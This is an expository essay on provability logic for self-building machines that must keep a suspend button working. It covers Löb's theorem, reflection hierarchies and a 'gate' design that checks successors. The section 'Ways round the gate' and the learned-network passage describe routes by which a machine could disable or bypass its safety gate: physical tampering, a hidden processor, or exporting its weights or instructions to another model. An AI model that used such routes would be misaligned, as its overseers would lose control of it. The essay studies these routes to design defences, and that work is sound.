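By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent T does not prove H*(s₀). A parent that reasons only in T therefore has to refuse s₀, even though s₀ will never build anything.

Weaver's remedy for the assistant doesn't help here. Suppose a proof of □H*(s₀) were enough to permit building s₀. Since H*(s₀) is equivalent to Con(T), that proof would give a proof of □Con(T). The formal version of Gödel's second theorem, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, then yields a proof of □(0 = 1). So the parent could find the proof it needs only if T proved its own inconsistency.

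What the parent can prove in T is tantalisingly close to what it wants. For any successor s of the kind described earlier,

T ⊢ ∀h □C(s, h).

Take any history h. If C(s, h) holds, T proves it by running the simulation. If C(s, h) fails, some machine y built by s leads to the violation, even though s had a proof of H*(y). T then proves both C(y, h) and its negation, so it proves everything, including C(s, h). The parent can therefore establish ∀h □C(s, h), meaning that T proves C(s, h) for each history separately. To conclude that s behaves well in every history, the parent would have to infer ∀h C(s, h) from this. Weaver shows, using an argument of the same form that he credits to Solomon Feferman, that no consistent theory extending Peano arithmetic can make this inference in general.

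Changing the rule again, so that a proof of ∀h □C(y, h) permits building y, would only move the gap up one level, because the successor would use the new rule too. If the successor built a machine that misbehaved in some history, the parent could conclude only that T proves its own inconsistency, but it needs the stronger conclusion that T *is* inconsistent.

### Why goals need more trust

A successor can be consistent and still have false beliefs. For example, let P be Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so P is also consistent, even though its added axiom is false. Weaver uses the same theory to show that consistency alone can be too weak an assumption.

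Let m be a machine that checks the numbers in order for one that encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic, and pulls the lever if it finds one. P proves that m will eventually pull the lever, but m never will. A successor that reasons in P and wants the lever pulled might therefore build m and switch itself off, leaving the lever unpulled forever. The same successor is still completely reliable about the suspend button, because P is consistent, and so every machine for which P proves H* does satisfy H*.

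The difference comes from the form of the two claims. "Some machine eventually pulls the lever" is a Σ₁ sentence. No finite history can refute it, so a theory can prove it even if it is false and still be consistent. To trust the successor's proofs of such claims, the parent must assume that T is *1-consistent*, meaning that T proves no false Σ₁ sentence. According to *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), a single sentence of arithmetic, written 1-Con(T) here, can express the corresponding reflection principle. If the successor has to act at a fixed tick, D(b) is checkable and every sentence D(b) → G in the argument about goals is Σ₁, so 1-Con(T) supplies the missing line 3.

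This assumption is strictly stronger than Con(T). It implies Con(T) because an inconsistent theory proves false Σ₁ sentences. To see that Con(T) doesn't imply it, suppose that T is 1-consistent, and therefore consistent. If T + Con(T) were inconsistent, T would prove the Σ₁ sentence "T is inconsistent", which by 1-consistency would have to be true, contradicting the consistency of T. So 1-Con(T) implies that T + Con(T) is consistent. If T + Con(T) could prove 1-Con(T), it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem forbids unless it is inconsistent. A parent with exactly the axioms it needs for the button therefore can't extend the same general trust to its successor's proofs about the lever.

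A parent that does assume 1-Con(T) can also trust a successor that reasons in T + Con(T) to keep the button, and that successor can trust one that reasons in T. Each theory is weaker than the one before, and a sequence built this way eventually ends.

Even if the designers care only about the button, they should have a reason to believe slightly more than Con(T), namely that T does not prove its own inconsistency. Adding Con(T) is safe only if this holds. For example, P is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, so P + Con(P) is inconsistent, and a parent with those axioms could prove H* for any machine, including ℓ. Designers who think the axioms of T are true will easily accept the extra assumption, but the parent can't check it for them.

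Recurring goals need no assumption beyond 1-consistency. Suppose the lever springs back from time to time, and the successor claims that after every return some machine eventually pulls it again. If T proves this claim, it also proves, for each particular return, the Σ₁ claim that some machine later pulls the lever. If the general claim is false, one of these Σ₁ claims is false, and a 1-consistent T cannot prove it.

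It doesn't rule out an error about whether the lever will eventually stay down for good. Trusting proofs that something holds forever after some tick requires a still stronger assumption. *The Reduction Property Revisited* (2019) describes the general pattern, in which reflection principles for successive classes of sentences correspond to stronger and stronger notions of consistency. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014) explains that restricted reflection principles over a weak base theory can replace induction axioms, so trusting more of the weak theory's proofs gives the same theorems as adding more induction.

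For an ordinary Σ₁ goal, though, a parent gains little from trusting T about everything rather than only about Σ₁ sentences. *On the conservation results for local reflection principles* (2023) restates a theorem of Beklemishev's which implies that adding T's full soundness schema to T proves no more Σ₁ sentences than adding only its Σ₁ instances. The theorem doesn't extend to Π₁ sentences with Con(T) in place of the Σ₁ instances, because the full schema proves that T + Con(T) is consistent, a Π₁ sentence that T + Con(T) cannot prove.

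Adding a deadline to a goal can reduce what a parent must assume to what it must assume for the suspend button. "Whenever the lever springs back, some machine pulls it within 100 ticks" is a Π₁ sentence, because any failure shows up in a finite history. A parent that assumes only Con(T) can believe its successor's proof of that sentence. If the designers delete "within 100 ticks", the parent needs 1-Con(T) to believe the proof.

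## Checking the successor's code instead of trusting its proofs

The direct proof of H*(s) failed because the successor s chose what to build by looking for proofs, and the parent couldn't show that those proofs were right. The parent can avoid this problem if the successor instead runs a fixed test on the text of each design, because T can prove exactly what such a test accepts. This works only if every machine in the line carries the same piece of code and nothing else in the machine can bypass it.

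### The gate

The following design is for the example world and is not a published result. Every machine's program has two parts, a *controller* and a *gate*. The controller holds everything that makes the machine useful, such as its model of the world, its plans and its search for better designs. The gate is a short program, identical in every machine, that handles every motor command and every act of building. The processor runs only the gate, which reads the controller as data and carries out a limited number of the controller's instructions per tick. None of those instructions can write to the output register, to the gate's memory or to another machine, so the controller can only compute and submit requests.

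If the request is a motor command, the gate checks the latest reading from the button sensor. If the reading is "up", the gate writes the command to the output register. If the reading is "down", or if the machine has just started and has no reading yet, the gate writes zero. The sensor runs one tick late and the gate needs one tick to react, so the output at tick t depends on the button's position at t − 2. H forbids a command at t only when the button has been down since t − 3, so the gate blocks commands one tick earlier than H requires.

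When the controller asks to build a machine y, it gives the gate the complete design. The gate copies the design into its own memory, runs a test called Check(y) on the copy, and builds y from that copy if it passes. If the gate tested the design where the controller keeps it, the controller could change the design between the test and construction. The test may take many ticks, so the gate does a little of it at each tick and keeps reading the sensor. The gate handles a request to rewrite the machine's own program the same way.

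Check(y) compares texts. It passes y if all of these conditions hold:

- y's program contains a symbol-for-symbol copy of the gate, and the processor starts there.
- The rest of the program is data for the gate to interpret.
- The body follows a standard plan, with one processor, a working button sensor and no connection to the motors except through the output register.

Check is part of the gate and compares designs with the gate's code. The gate can read that code from memory, so the code doesn't have to contain a copy of itself.

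### One induction for all descendants

The parent needs to prove a single general statement:

T ⊢ ∀y (Check(y) → H*(y)).

The proof has four lines:

1. For every y, if Check(y), then H(y).
2. For all y and z, if Check(y) and y builds z, then Check(z).
3. If Check(y), then every machine in every finite chain that starts with y passes Check.
4. If Check(y), then H*(y), from lines 1 and 3.

Line 1 uses the invariant that the gate's code is intact and that the register holds zero unless the reading behind it was "up". The invariant holds when y is switched on, because y passed Check. Every tick preserves it, because only the gate's instructions run and none of them alters the gate. Line 2 follows from the part of the gate that handles building.

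Line 3 is an induction on the length of the chain. A chain of one machine is y, which passes Check by assumption. If every machine in a chain of length n passes Check, then by line 2 so does anything the last machine builds, which gives the result for length n + 1. Peano arithmetic can carry out this induction because one number can encode a finite chain.

The new proof uses Check(y) → H*(y) where the direct proof needed □H*(y) → H*(y). Descendants run a test instead of relying on a proof, so the argument never requires T to prove that its own proofs are sound. This is consistent with Löb's theorem, which allows T to prove □H*(y) → H*(y) exactly when T can prove H*(y). For any y that passes Check, T can prove H*(y) by running the test and applying the general statement.

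The successor s₀ builds the lever-puller ℓ if it finds a proof that ℓ is safe. In the gated version of s₀, this search program sits behind a gate. If T is inconsistent, the search succeeds and the controller sends the gate a request to build ℓ. But ℓ's program contains no gate, so ℓ fails Check and the gate builds nothing. T can therefore prove that the gated version of s₀ satisfies H*, whether or not T is consistent.

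In program verification, *proof by reflection* similarly replaces many proofs with one. As *MirrorShard* (2013) explains, a theorem prover can justify each of its decisions in primitive steps, or its developers can verify the prover itself, after which nobody needs to audit its outputs. As far as MirrorShard's developers knew, this method had been used only on fairly focused problems in domains known in advance. Comparing a program with a fixed template is an extremely focused problem.

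The drawback is that Check rejects many harmless machines. A machine with no motors satisfies H* whatever its program does, but it fails Check if it lacks the gate. The designers can add more templates, but they have to do so, and prove lines 1 and 2 for the enlarged test, before the first machine starts.

### Descendants that must hold proofs

H is unusually easy to enforce, because a sensor reading is enough to determine whether the gate should let a command through. For other conditions this isn't possible. Suppose S(a) means "action a will never lead to a blocked control-room door". No sensor shows this, so the gate lets a motor command a through only if the controller supplies a proof of S(a) in T, which the gate checks line by line. The machine still builds only machines that have the same gate.

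The same induction, carried out inside T, then shows that if y passes the test, S(a) is provable in T for every action a that y or any of its descendants takes. This invariant tiles, meaning that the parent can prove it for all later generations at once, and each descendant can do the same for its own successors.

But the parent has only proved □S(a), and to conclude S(a) it would need the soundness schema. Someone outside the system who trusts T can conclude S(a). For this S, a human designer needs only to believe that T is consistent, because "the door is never blocked" is a Π₁ sentence. The parent can't conclude S(a) unless its axioms go beyond T, the approach taken in the next section.

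An agent can live with this gap if its own rule for building doesn't demand the missing conclusion. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe such a rule in their 2013 paper. They split the agent's actions into external ones, which affect the world, and internal ones, which change the agent. In slightly simplified form, their criterion K(a) is this:

- If a is external, then taking a achieves the goal G.
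- If a is internal, then after a the agent takes only actions b for which T proves K(b).

The agent acts only on a proof of K(a). To approve a new version of itself, it has to prove that the new version will act on proofs, but not that those proofs are right.

The split is essential. If we used one criterion for all actions and defined K(a) as "a is safe, or T proves K(a)", T would prove □K(a) → K(a) directly from the definition. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove K(a) for every action, including the most dangerous ones. Under the split criterion, a proof about what T can prove is not enough to approve an external action, which must achieve the goal.

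The split criterion differs from the gate in a way that matters after the first generation, because the agent also relies on proofs for internal actions. It can show that its successor's actions have proofs of K, but it can show only that T proves that the actions of its successor's successor have such proofs. Each further generation adds another "T proves that". The parent, reasoning in T, can't remove any of these additions, though an outsider who believes that T is 1-consistent can remove them one by one, because each is a claim that some proof exists. A gate with a mechanical test avoids the build-up because line 2 of the induction is about what machines do, not what T proves they do.

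Weaver proposes a different division, in which the second agent may think but not act. It serves as a theorem-proving assistant, and the first agent only decides whether to rely on particular results. For a machine that modifies itself, he suggests, this could mean restricting which parts of its source code it may rewrite. The gate is one way to do this, with a freely changeable controller that only computes and a fixed part that acts. Weaver doesn't specify which parts to protect or how a machine would enforce the restriction on its successors, both of which Check handles.

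### Theorem provers that work this way

Robin Milner's LCF, a proof assistant from the 1970s, is an early example of a gate of this kind built to protect mathematical proofs. According to *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of software verification, Milner defined a theorem as a data type whose predefined values are axioms and whose only operations are rules of inference. Users could write search procedures of any complexity, called tactics, in the programming language ML, but even a badly written tactic could produce a theorem only by applying the rules. Tactics correspond to the controller and the theorem type to the gate.

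The survey adds that a tactic might never terminate. The gate has the same limitation, since it can keep a controller from doing harm but can't make it do anything useful.

Unlike LCF, Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis wrote for his doctoral thesis, replaces its own gate. *Metamath Zero* (2019), which presents a later prover with similar aims, describes the process. Milawa starts with a verifier A simple enough for a person to inspect. A proves that a more powerful verifier B is correct, B does the same for C, and after about a dozen more steps the verifier is practical enough to prove A correct. Magnus Myreen later produced Jitawa, a verified runtime for the programming language Lisp that can run Milawa, which extended the guarantee to the software underneath the prover.

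"Correct" has a modest meaning here. What A proves about B is that if B accepts a proof of φ, then A's rules also allow a proof of φ:

for every φ, if B accepts a proof of φ, then φ is provable by A's rules.

Both halves are about whether φ is provable, not whether it is true. A never has to prove its own soundness, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. B can check large proofs that would take A far too long, but A could in principle prove any theorem that B can.

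Someone still has to decide to use B based on A's proof. If the proved claim were false, B would accept some φ that A's rules can't prove, yet A's rules would prove the false Σ₁ sentence that a proof of φ exists. Anyone who believes that A's logic is 1-consistent, meaning that it proves no false Σ₁ sentences, can therefore switch to B safely. In Milawa, this belief came from the human designers.

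The last step, in which the final verifier proves A correct, offers limited reassurance. *Metamath Zero* calls a theorem prover that proves its own correctness "a type of circular proof". *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) explains that a bug in a prover may be what allows it to prove that it has no bug. If prover A shows that prover B is correct, somebody still has to trust A, even if A and B are the same program. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) raises the same problem for self-verifying programs, which people often propose as a way to avoid an endless series of verifiers.

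So people have to inspect the first gate themselves, along with the formula H* and the description of the world in T. The gate is short, which helps. The Metamath Zero project similarly counts both the verifier's binary code and the statement of the correctness theorem as things its users must trust.

### Replacing the gate

If the gate never changes, every descendant has to use a processor that can run the original gate's instructions, and Check accepts only the body plans that the designers thought of. After a few generations, the controllers may well have found a better gate.

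Suppose the gate can also build a machine z with a different gate if the controller supplies a proof in T of H*(z). Line 2 of the induction then fails, because z doesn't pass Check. To repair it, the parent would need to prove that H*(z) is true whenever T proves it, which is the line of the direct proof that Löb's theorem rules out.

A more cautious rule also fails. Under this rule, the gate accepts a replacement only with a proof in T that the old and new gates give the same output for every input. This would permit faster gates but no change in behaviour. The parent still has to infer "they agree" from "T proves that they agree". The claim that they agree is a Π₁ sentence, so adding Con(T) as an axiom would be enough, but T can't prove Con(T). An agent that upgraded its gate by Milawa's method would face a similar problem, and would have no human outside the system to supply the missing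 belief.

The gate can check part of the successor's code by direct comparison instead of by proof. The code that silences the motors has few inputs. If it reads one sensor bit, three bits of internal memory and a 16-bit command, there are 2²⁰ combinations, about a million. The gate can run the old and new code on all of them and accept the new code if every result matches. T can prove that this test is reliable because it covers every case. The test doesn't work for the code that handles building, because designs can be of any length and no finite comparison covers them all.

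The designers could also approve new gates themselves, for example by signing them with a secret key. Check would accept any gate with a valid signature, and the proof would also have to assume that the designers sign only good gates and never lose the key. Progress would then depend on people understanding each new gate, which gets harder if the machines' designs advance beyond what people can follow.

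How much this restriction matters depends on what the gate has to do. A gate that only silences some motors and compares some texts can be simple. A descendant can then replace its planning system, its learning method and its model of the world without changing the gate. The restriction is more serious if descendants are to have radically new bodies, or if the safety condition requires judgement.

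### Ways round the gate

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff raise an objection to their own split criterion. If an agent has one rule for changing itself and another for acting on the world, it can build an external device that makes a change the first rule forbids. They think an agent should regard itself as part of the world, with no boundary where different rules begin.

The gate is open to the same objection. A machine could stack some parts on a ledge, tie a rope to a lever and pull it, causing a weight to fall on the machine's own memory and damage the gate. The contraption has no program, so the gate never receives a request to build a machine, and each motor command looks harmless. This can't happen in the example world, because we may stipulate that programs change only through building requests. Line 1 of the proof uses this stipulation in assuming that only the gate's instructions can alter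 memory.

Designers would have to make the premise true, or nearly true. They could put the gate in read-only memory inside a hard casing that cuts power to the motors if opened. Or they could limit motor commands to a small set and prove that no sequence of them can damage a gate. Both methods need a description of the physical world in T, and the second also makes the machine less useful. Having the gate predict the physical effects of every command would defeat the purpose, because the gate would then need a model of the world as good as the controller's.

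A machine may also contain an intact gate that no longer controls anything. A second processor could be wired to the motors, or the controller could hold a spare driver that writes to the output register directly. A test that only looked for a copy of the gate would pass both designs. Check therefore has to examine the whole machine, and most of its work is ruling out other routes to the motors.

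Interpreting the controller one instruction at a time makes it easy to protect memory but slows the controller down. Running the controller directly on the processor is faster, but Check must then establish that none of the controller's instructions can reach protected memory. Direct execution also makes new faults possible. For example, a busy controller might keep the processor from running the gate, leaving the last motor command in the register after someone has pressed the button. A register that resets to zero at every tick unless the gate writes to it prevents this.

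Such gaps occur in real verifiers. *Metamath Zero* discusses an early case in which the prover HOL Light verified its own implementation. The verification didn't cover OCaml, the programming language the prover ran in, and according to its documentation, someone could make the prover unsound by exploiting strings that can be changed after they are created. The rules of inference were correct, but other code could tamper with the data they relied on.

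### Rice's theorem and programs that keep changing

Rice's theorem (1953) generalises the earlier result that no algorithm can decide H for every machine. It covers any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide from the text of an arbitrary program whether it has such a property. People sometimes conclude that a successor's safety cannot be checked automatically.

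Check doesn't contradict the theorem, because it decides whether a text has a certain form and does not decide H. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that such structural properties are decidable but sets them aside, arguing that safety concerns what a system does and not its source code. Yet a structural property can guarantee a behavioural one, as Check(y) guarantees H*(y). Check therefore never accepts an unsafe machine, though it may reject a safe one, because H*(y) does not guarantee Check(y).

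Program analysis tools rely on the same asymmetry. A tool may sort the states of a program into finitely many groups, draw an arrow wherever a step from one group to another might be possible, and look for a path to a bad group. If it finds no path, the program is safe, but a path it does find may be a false alarm. Programmers deal with false alarms by rewriting the code until the tool can verify it, and an agent that designs its own successors can do the same.

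Gumbau Mezquita's main result about self-modification applies Rice's theorem to the change from one version of a program to the next. Let Φ be a rule that turns every program into its next version, so that programs that compute the same thing have next versions that compute the same thing. Assume that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that a program that never gives any output is unsafe and has an unsafe next version. Then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether Φ leaves its safety status unchanged. Rice's theorem applies because this property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't.

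The assumption about programs without output fails for the suspend button, because a machine that does nothing satisfies H*. But the same proof still works if the do-nothing program is safe and Φ keeps it safe.

The assumption that Φ makes some safe program unsafe is more important. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that designers can avoid it by restricting Φ to a small, fixed set of permitted changes. The theorem then "simply does not apply", although the system becomes less able to improve itself. A gate restricts Φ in this way. Even if Φ makes some machines without a gate unsafe, the theorem rules out only an algorithm that gives the right answer for every program. For gated machines, the right answer is always that the next version is safe.

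The paper also concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that eventually stops changing what it computes. This much stronger claim does not follow from the theorem, and a small example refutes it. Call a program safe if it returns a number for every input, which is one of the paper's examples of a safety property. Let Φ turn a program p into a program that first computes p(0). If the result is 0, the new program runs forever. Otherwise it returns p(n) + 1 on input n.

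This Φ satisfies all the assumptions. It turns the program that always returns 0, which is safe, into one that never returns anything, and a program that never returns anything stays that way. But if the first program always returns 1, the next always returns 2, the one after that always returns 3, and so on. Every version computes something different, and a short induction proves that every version is safe. Gated machines can likewise have a different controller in every generation.

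Another of the paper's theorems is a good argument for reading code instead of testing behaviour. Consider a verifier that checks only a program's results on finitely many inputs and accepts the program if they are all correct. For any such verifier, there is a sequence of programs that it accepts at every stage, even though each one behaves badly on every input outside the test. Check judges designs by their text, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But Check also rejects some machines whose behaviour is faultless, and the paper argues that verifiers which do so add no trust. That argument seems wrong for a builder, who could lose everything by accepting a bad machine but would lose only an opportunity by rejecting a good one.

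Gumbau Mezquita is right that timing matters. If a new version starts to act before the verifier has finished with it, there is a period in which nobody knows whether it is safe. The gate avoids this by leaving a new machine switched off until Check has finished, which takes time roughly proportional to the length of the design. The paper's worst-case estimates are far higher, because they concern verifiers that have to settle arbitrary questions about behaviour. (Limiting the length of a machine's run also makes such questions decidable, though often at enormous cost.)

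The same distinction answers the paper's argument that only a general AI can audit another general AI, and that every supervisor therefore needs a supervisor of its own. A gate does not need comparable intelligence because it does not predict what the controller will do.

### A learned network behind the gate

Since the induction assumes nothing about the controller, the controller can be a neural network with billions of learned weights that nobody knows how to interpret. The weights are data to the gate, so training can change them at every tick without requiring a new proof. A large network needs special chips to run at a useful speed, and if these chips can write to memory directly, the body plan has to prevent them from writing to the gate's memory and the output register.

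The guarantee is still exactly H*, so while the button is up the network can lock the operator out of the control room or cut the signal wire. Requiring a proof of safety for each command would prevent some of these actions in theory, but a network that steers a crane through a busy yard could seldom supply one, because nobody has an exact description of the yard to base a proof on.

Building a machine is also harder to define. Suppose the factory has a cable to the outside, and the network sends its own weights through it to somebody else's computer. The gate receives a long list of numbers instead of a design. If the computer then runs the network, it becomes a new machine with no gate, and the designers would surely want to count it as a successor. The network might not even need to send its weights. It could send a paragraph of plain English asking another company's language model to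 operate a second crane. Check has no template for such a paragraph, even though it functions as a program.

The designers could treat every outgoing message as a request to build and apply Check to it. Check would then reject nearly all ordinary messages because they contain no copy of the gate, leaving the cable almost useless. Otherwise, the designers must distinguish harmless messages from those that set another machine to work, which depends on what the receiver will do with them. They can't determine that by testing a message's text unless they also know and control the receiver.

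## Trusting a successor that acts on its own proofs

A gate with fixed templates keeps the suspend button working, but it stops all descendants from building machines that the templates don't cover. A successor that may build whatever it can prove safe isn't restricted to those templates, but the parent has to rely on the successor's proofs. To trust that the button will keep working, the parent needs to assume only that the theory used in those proofs is consistent.

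Let M(S) be a machine that stays silent whenever its sensor shows a press, and that builds a machine y only if it holds a proof of H*(y) in the theory S. From here on, every theory contains at least Peano arithmetic unless the text says otherwise. The consistency argument for the direct proof then gives a general rule:

*If a theory proves Con(S), it also proves H*(M(S)).*

By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent S does not prove Con(S), so M(S) can't use this rule to approve a copy of itself. Either the successor has to use a different theory, or M(S) has to prove something other than H*.

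### Theories of decreasing strength

The simplest method is to give the parent a stock of consistency statements and let each generation use one up. Start from T and add three:

- T₁ = T + Con(T)
- T₂ = T₁ + Con(T₁)
- T₃ = T₂ + Con(T₂)

A parent that reasons in T₃ can prove Con(T₂), so it can build M(T₂). That machine can prove Con(T₁) and build M(T₁), which can prove Con(T) and build M(T). The chain of proof-reliant machines ends there, after three generations. M(T) can still build a machine for which T proves H* on other grounds, such as a gated machine or one that builds nothing.

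Fallenstein and Soares describe the same method with the full soundness schema instead of the consistency statements. Their agent starts with a theory seven levels above ZFC and can rewrite itself seven times. To show that all the levels are consistent, they assume there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists. They do not find this solution particularly satisfactory.

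This approach may work better for the suspend button than it appears to. The last machine loses very little mathematics, since it still has every axiom of T. Only the permission to rewrite runs out, and the designers can easily provide a large supply. They can define the whole sequence of theories once and then write the level in digits, so Con(Tₙ) is hardly longer for n = 10¹⁰⁰ than for n = 2. A line of machines that started at level 10¹⁰⁰ and used up a billion levels per second would last more than 10⁸³ years. The designers also don't have to assume much more to trust a high level than a low one. If the axioms of Tₙ are true, Tₙ is consistent, so the axioms of the next theory are true as well.

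A line of machines can also avoid wasting levels on trivial rewrites by using one up only when it replaces its gate. Suppose a gate accepts a design y if y contains an exact copy of the gate or the controller supplies a proof of H*(y) in Tₙ. If Tₙ is consistent, every machine with this gate satisfies H*, because any chain of its descendants consists of machines with the same gate, possibly followed by a machine that some descendant correctly proved safe and that machine's own descendants.

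Ordinals, which extend the counting numbers, allow longer chains. The first ordinal after all the finite ones is ω. Let T_ω be T with Con(Tₙ) added for every finite n. A machine that reasons in T_ω can build M(Tₙ) for any finite n, so the designers don't have to fix the number of generations in advance. T_{ω+1} adds Con(T_ω) to T_ω, which permits one more rewrite before a machine has to choose n. A machine at level ω·2 can pick any finite number m and build a machine at level ω + m. After m more rewrites the line reaches level ω, where a descendant picks n.

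*Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) defines such hierarchies for reflection principles in general. The theory at position α is T plus the reflection principle for each theory at an earlier position.

If each machine's theory is at a lower ordinal level than its parent's, the line of machines must end, whichever ordinal it starts from, even if nobody can say beforehand how many generations it will take. Every non-empty collection of ordinals has a least member, so an endless line would have a lowest level. That is impossible, because the next machine's level would be lower.

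### Chains without a bottom

One might try to leave out the bottom and number the theories upwards, so that each is T plus the consistency of the next:

Uₙ = T + Con(Uₙ₊₁), for n = 0, 1, 2, …

The definition explains each theory in terms of one it hasn't yet explained, which looks circular, but Will Sawin and Fallenstein showed that this is harmless. Stiennon reports in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* that exactly one sequence of theories satisfies a definition of this kind.

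Unfortunately, all the theories in this sequence are inconsistent. Let X be the sentence "every Uₙ is inconsistent", and reason in T:

1. Suppose that T proves X.
2. Every Uₙ contains T, so every Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
3. Every Uₙ also has Con(Uₙ₊₁) as an axiom.
4. So every Uₙ is inconsistent, which is X.

This establishes □X → X in T, so by Löb's theorem T proves X. Each Uₙ contains T, so Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is inconsistent, which contradicts Uₙ's own axiom.

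The argument fails if and only if T cannot prove line 3 for all n at once. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently proved the general result, and Pakhomov and Walsh give a new proof. The result concerns theories that extend elementary arithmetic (EA), which is weaker than Peano arithmetic. If a program can list a sequence of such theories, and EA proves that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent, then the first theory is inconsistent. If each theory proves the next one consistent but EA can't prove that this holds throughout the sequence, the theories can all be consistent.

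Marcello Herreshoff's construction in the 2013 tiling paper uses this loophole. Let T be Peano arithmetic, and let ψ(n) say that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Herreshoff makes each theory's trust in the next conditional on ψ(n):

Uₙ = T + "if ψ(n), then whatever Uₙ₊₁ proves is true".

(The part in quotation marks is a schema, with one axiom for each sentence.) For any particular n, a machine can decode n and check that it is not a proof of a contradiction. So Uₙ proves ψ(n), and therefore also proves the soundness schema for Uₙ₊₁. But Peano arithmetic can't prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, because that would prove ZF consistent.

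*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) presents a very similar sequence and credits the technique to the logician Albert Visser. In the paper's version, if no number up to n encodes a contradiction in ZF, theory n asserts that the next theory is sound. Otherwise, theory n falls back on a weak arithmetic.

### What the endless chain gets wrong

Every theory in Herreshoff's sequence proves that ZF is inconsistent. The reason is a variant of the argument that sank the simpler sequence. Let φ be "ZF is inconsistent", and reason in Peano arithmetic:

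1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that every Uₙ proves φ.
2. Then every Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ proves φ.
3. If ψ(n) is true, Uₙ can check it and use its extra axiom to infer φ.
4. If ψ(n) is false, then n encodes a contradiction in ZF. Uₙ can verify that too, and it again proves φ.
5. So every Uₙ proves φ.

Löb's theorem implies that Peano arithmetic proves line 5 outright. If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, every theory in the sequence proves a falsehood.

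A cleverer condition than ψ would not help. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about infinite sequences of theories in which each theory extends Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound. Such theories have only *nonstandard models*, number systems with extra elements larger than every ordinary number, so none of them can be true of the ordinary numbers.

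This falsehood is dangerous when a successor has a goal. A machine whose goal is to get the lever pulled could rely on a device that pulls it only after finding a contradiction in ZF, just as the successor that reasoned in P could rely on one that waits for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic.

The machines are all wrong about set theory, but their errors don't affect the button. Their theories are consistent if ZF is, and a consistent theory proves no false Π₁ sentence, so none of them proves H*(y) for an unsafe y. M(U₀) can therefore build M(U₁), which can build M(U₂), and so on forever, and every machine in the line satisfies H*.

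If we need only Π₁ sentences, we can also remove the false belief. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a repair worked out with Paul Christiano at a workshop in December 2013. It replaces the soundness schema with a consistency statement:

Vₙ = Peano arithmetic + "if ψ(n), then Vₙ₊₁ is consistent".

The argument that these theories are consistent also explains how the sequence works:

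1. Suppose ZF is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that encodes a contradiction in it. Then ψ(n) is false and the extra axiom of Vₙ says nothing, so Vₙ amounts to Peano arithmetic.
2. Vₙ₋₁ then amounts to Peano arithmetic plus its consistency, Vₙ₋₂ adds the consistency of that theory, and so on up to V₀. ZF proves that all of these are consistent.
3. ZF therefore proves that if ZF is inconsistent, V₀ is consistent. Equivalently, ZF proves that if V₀ is inconsistent, ZF is consistent.
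4. If V₀ really were inconsistent, ZF could verify the contradiction and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent.

So V₀ is consistent if ZF is, and then so are all the others, since if Vₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Vₙ would prove both that Vₙ₊₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent. (Fallenstein uses ZFC, but the argument is the same.) In effect, the sequence is an ordinary decreasing chain that ends at the first contradiction in set theory. There is no such contradiction, so the chain never ends, but Peano arithmetic can't rule one out.

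These theories prove nothing false. The only axiom Vₙ adds to Peano arithmetic is that Vₙ₊₁ is consistent if ψ(n) holds, and this is true because Vₙ₊₁ is consistent. Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay had already shown that infinite sequences of this kind exist, in answer to a question from the logician Haim Gaifman. Fallenstein's note applies the idea to agents and gives "do not destroy the world" as an example of a goal it covers, provided a computer can check whether the world still exists at a given time.

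The suspend property fits this description. V₀ proves H*(M(V₁)), V₁ proves H*(M(V₂)), and the sequence can continue indefinitely. Each proof establishes H* itself, for all descendants and all time.

Every machine has to give its successor a higher number than its own, so no two generations can share a theory. This restriction can matter in practice, for example if machine 9 breaks down and has to restore a backup of machine 4. To use the general rule, V₉ would have to prove V₄ consistent. But V₄ proves everything that V₉ proves, so V₉ would also prove its own consistency. Machine 9 therefore has to change the backup's number to 10 before switching it on.

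Mathematical strength also falls with every generation, since Vₙ proves that Vₙ₊₁ is consistent and Vₙ₊₁ can't prove this itself. Fallenstein shows that the theories' *proof-theoretic ordinals*, the usual measure of their strength, nevertheless stay the same from some generation on, because they can't increase along the sequence or decrease forever. Fallenstein conjectures that they are the same from the start.

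The designers have to believe that ZF is consistent. If they want the machines to reason in ZFC instead of Peano arithmetic, ψ has to refer to a stronger theory. Fallenstein mentions a variant that avoids the outside theory, in which ψ(n) means that n does not encode a contradiction in V₀. The designers then need to believe only that Peano arithmetic stays consistent however many times one adds an axiom stating that the previous theory is consistent.

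### How much trust an endless chain can carry

Trust has intermediate degrees between consistency and full soundness, and logicians have found the degree at which endless chains become impossible. A parent needs 1-consistency to rely on a successor's proof that some machine eventually pulls the lever, and *2-consistency* to rely on a proof that the lever eventually goes down and stays down. A 2-consistent theory proves no false Σ₂ sentences, which have the form "there is a number n such that, for every number m, a checkable condition on n and m holds".

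Pakhomov and Walsh construct an infinite sequence of 1-consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is 1-consistent. The nth theory adds to EA the claim that some number p encodes a proof of a false Σ₁ sentence in a certain fragment of Peano arithmetic, and that one can repeat the step "assume the theory so far is 1-consistent" p − n times, starting from EA. No such p exists, so the claim is false, but it implies no false Σ₁ sentence.

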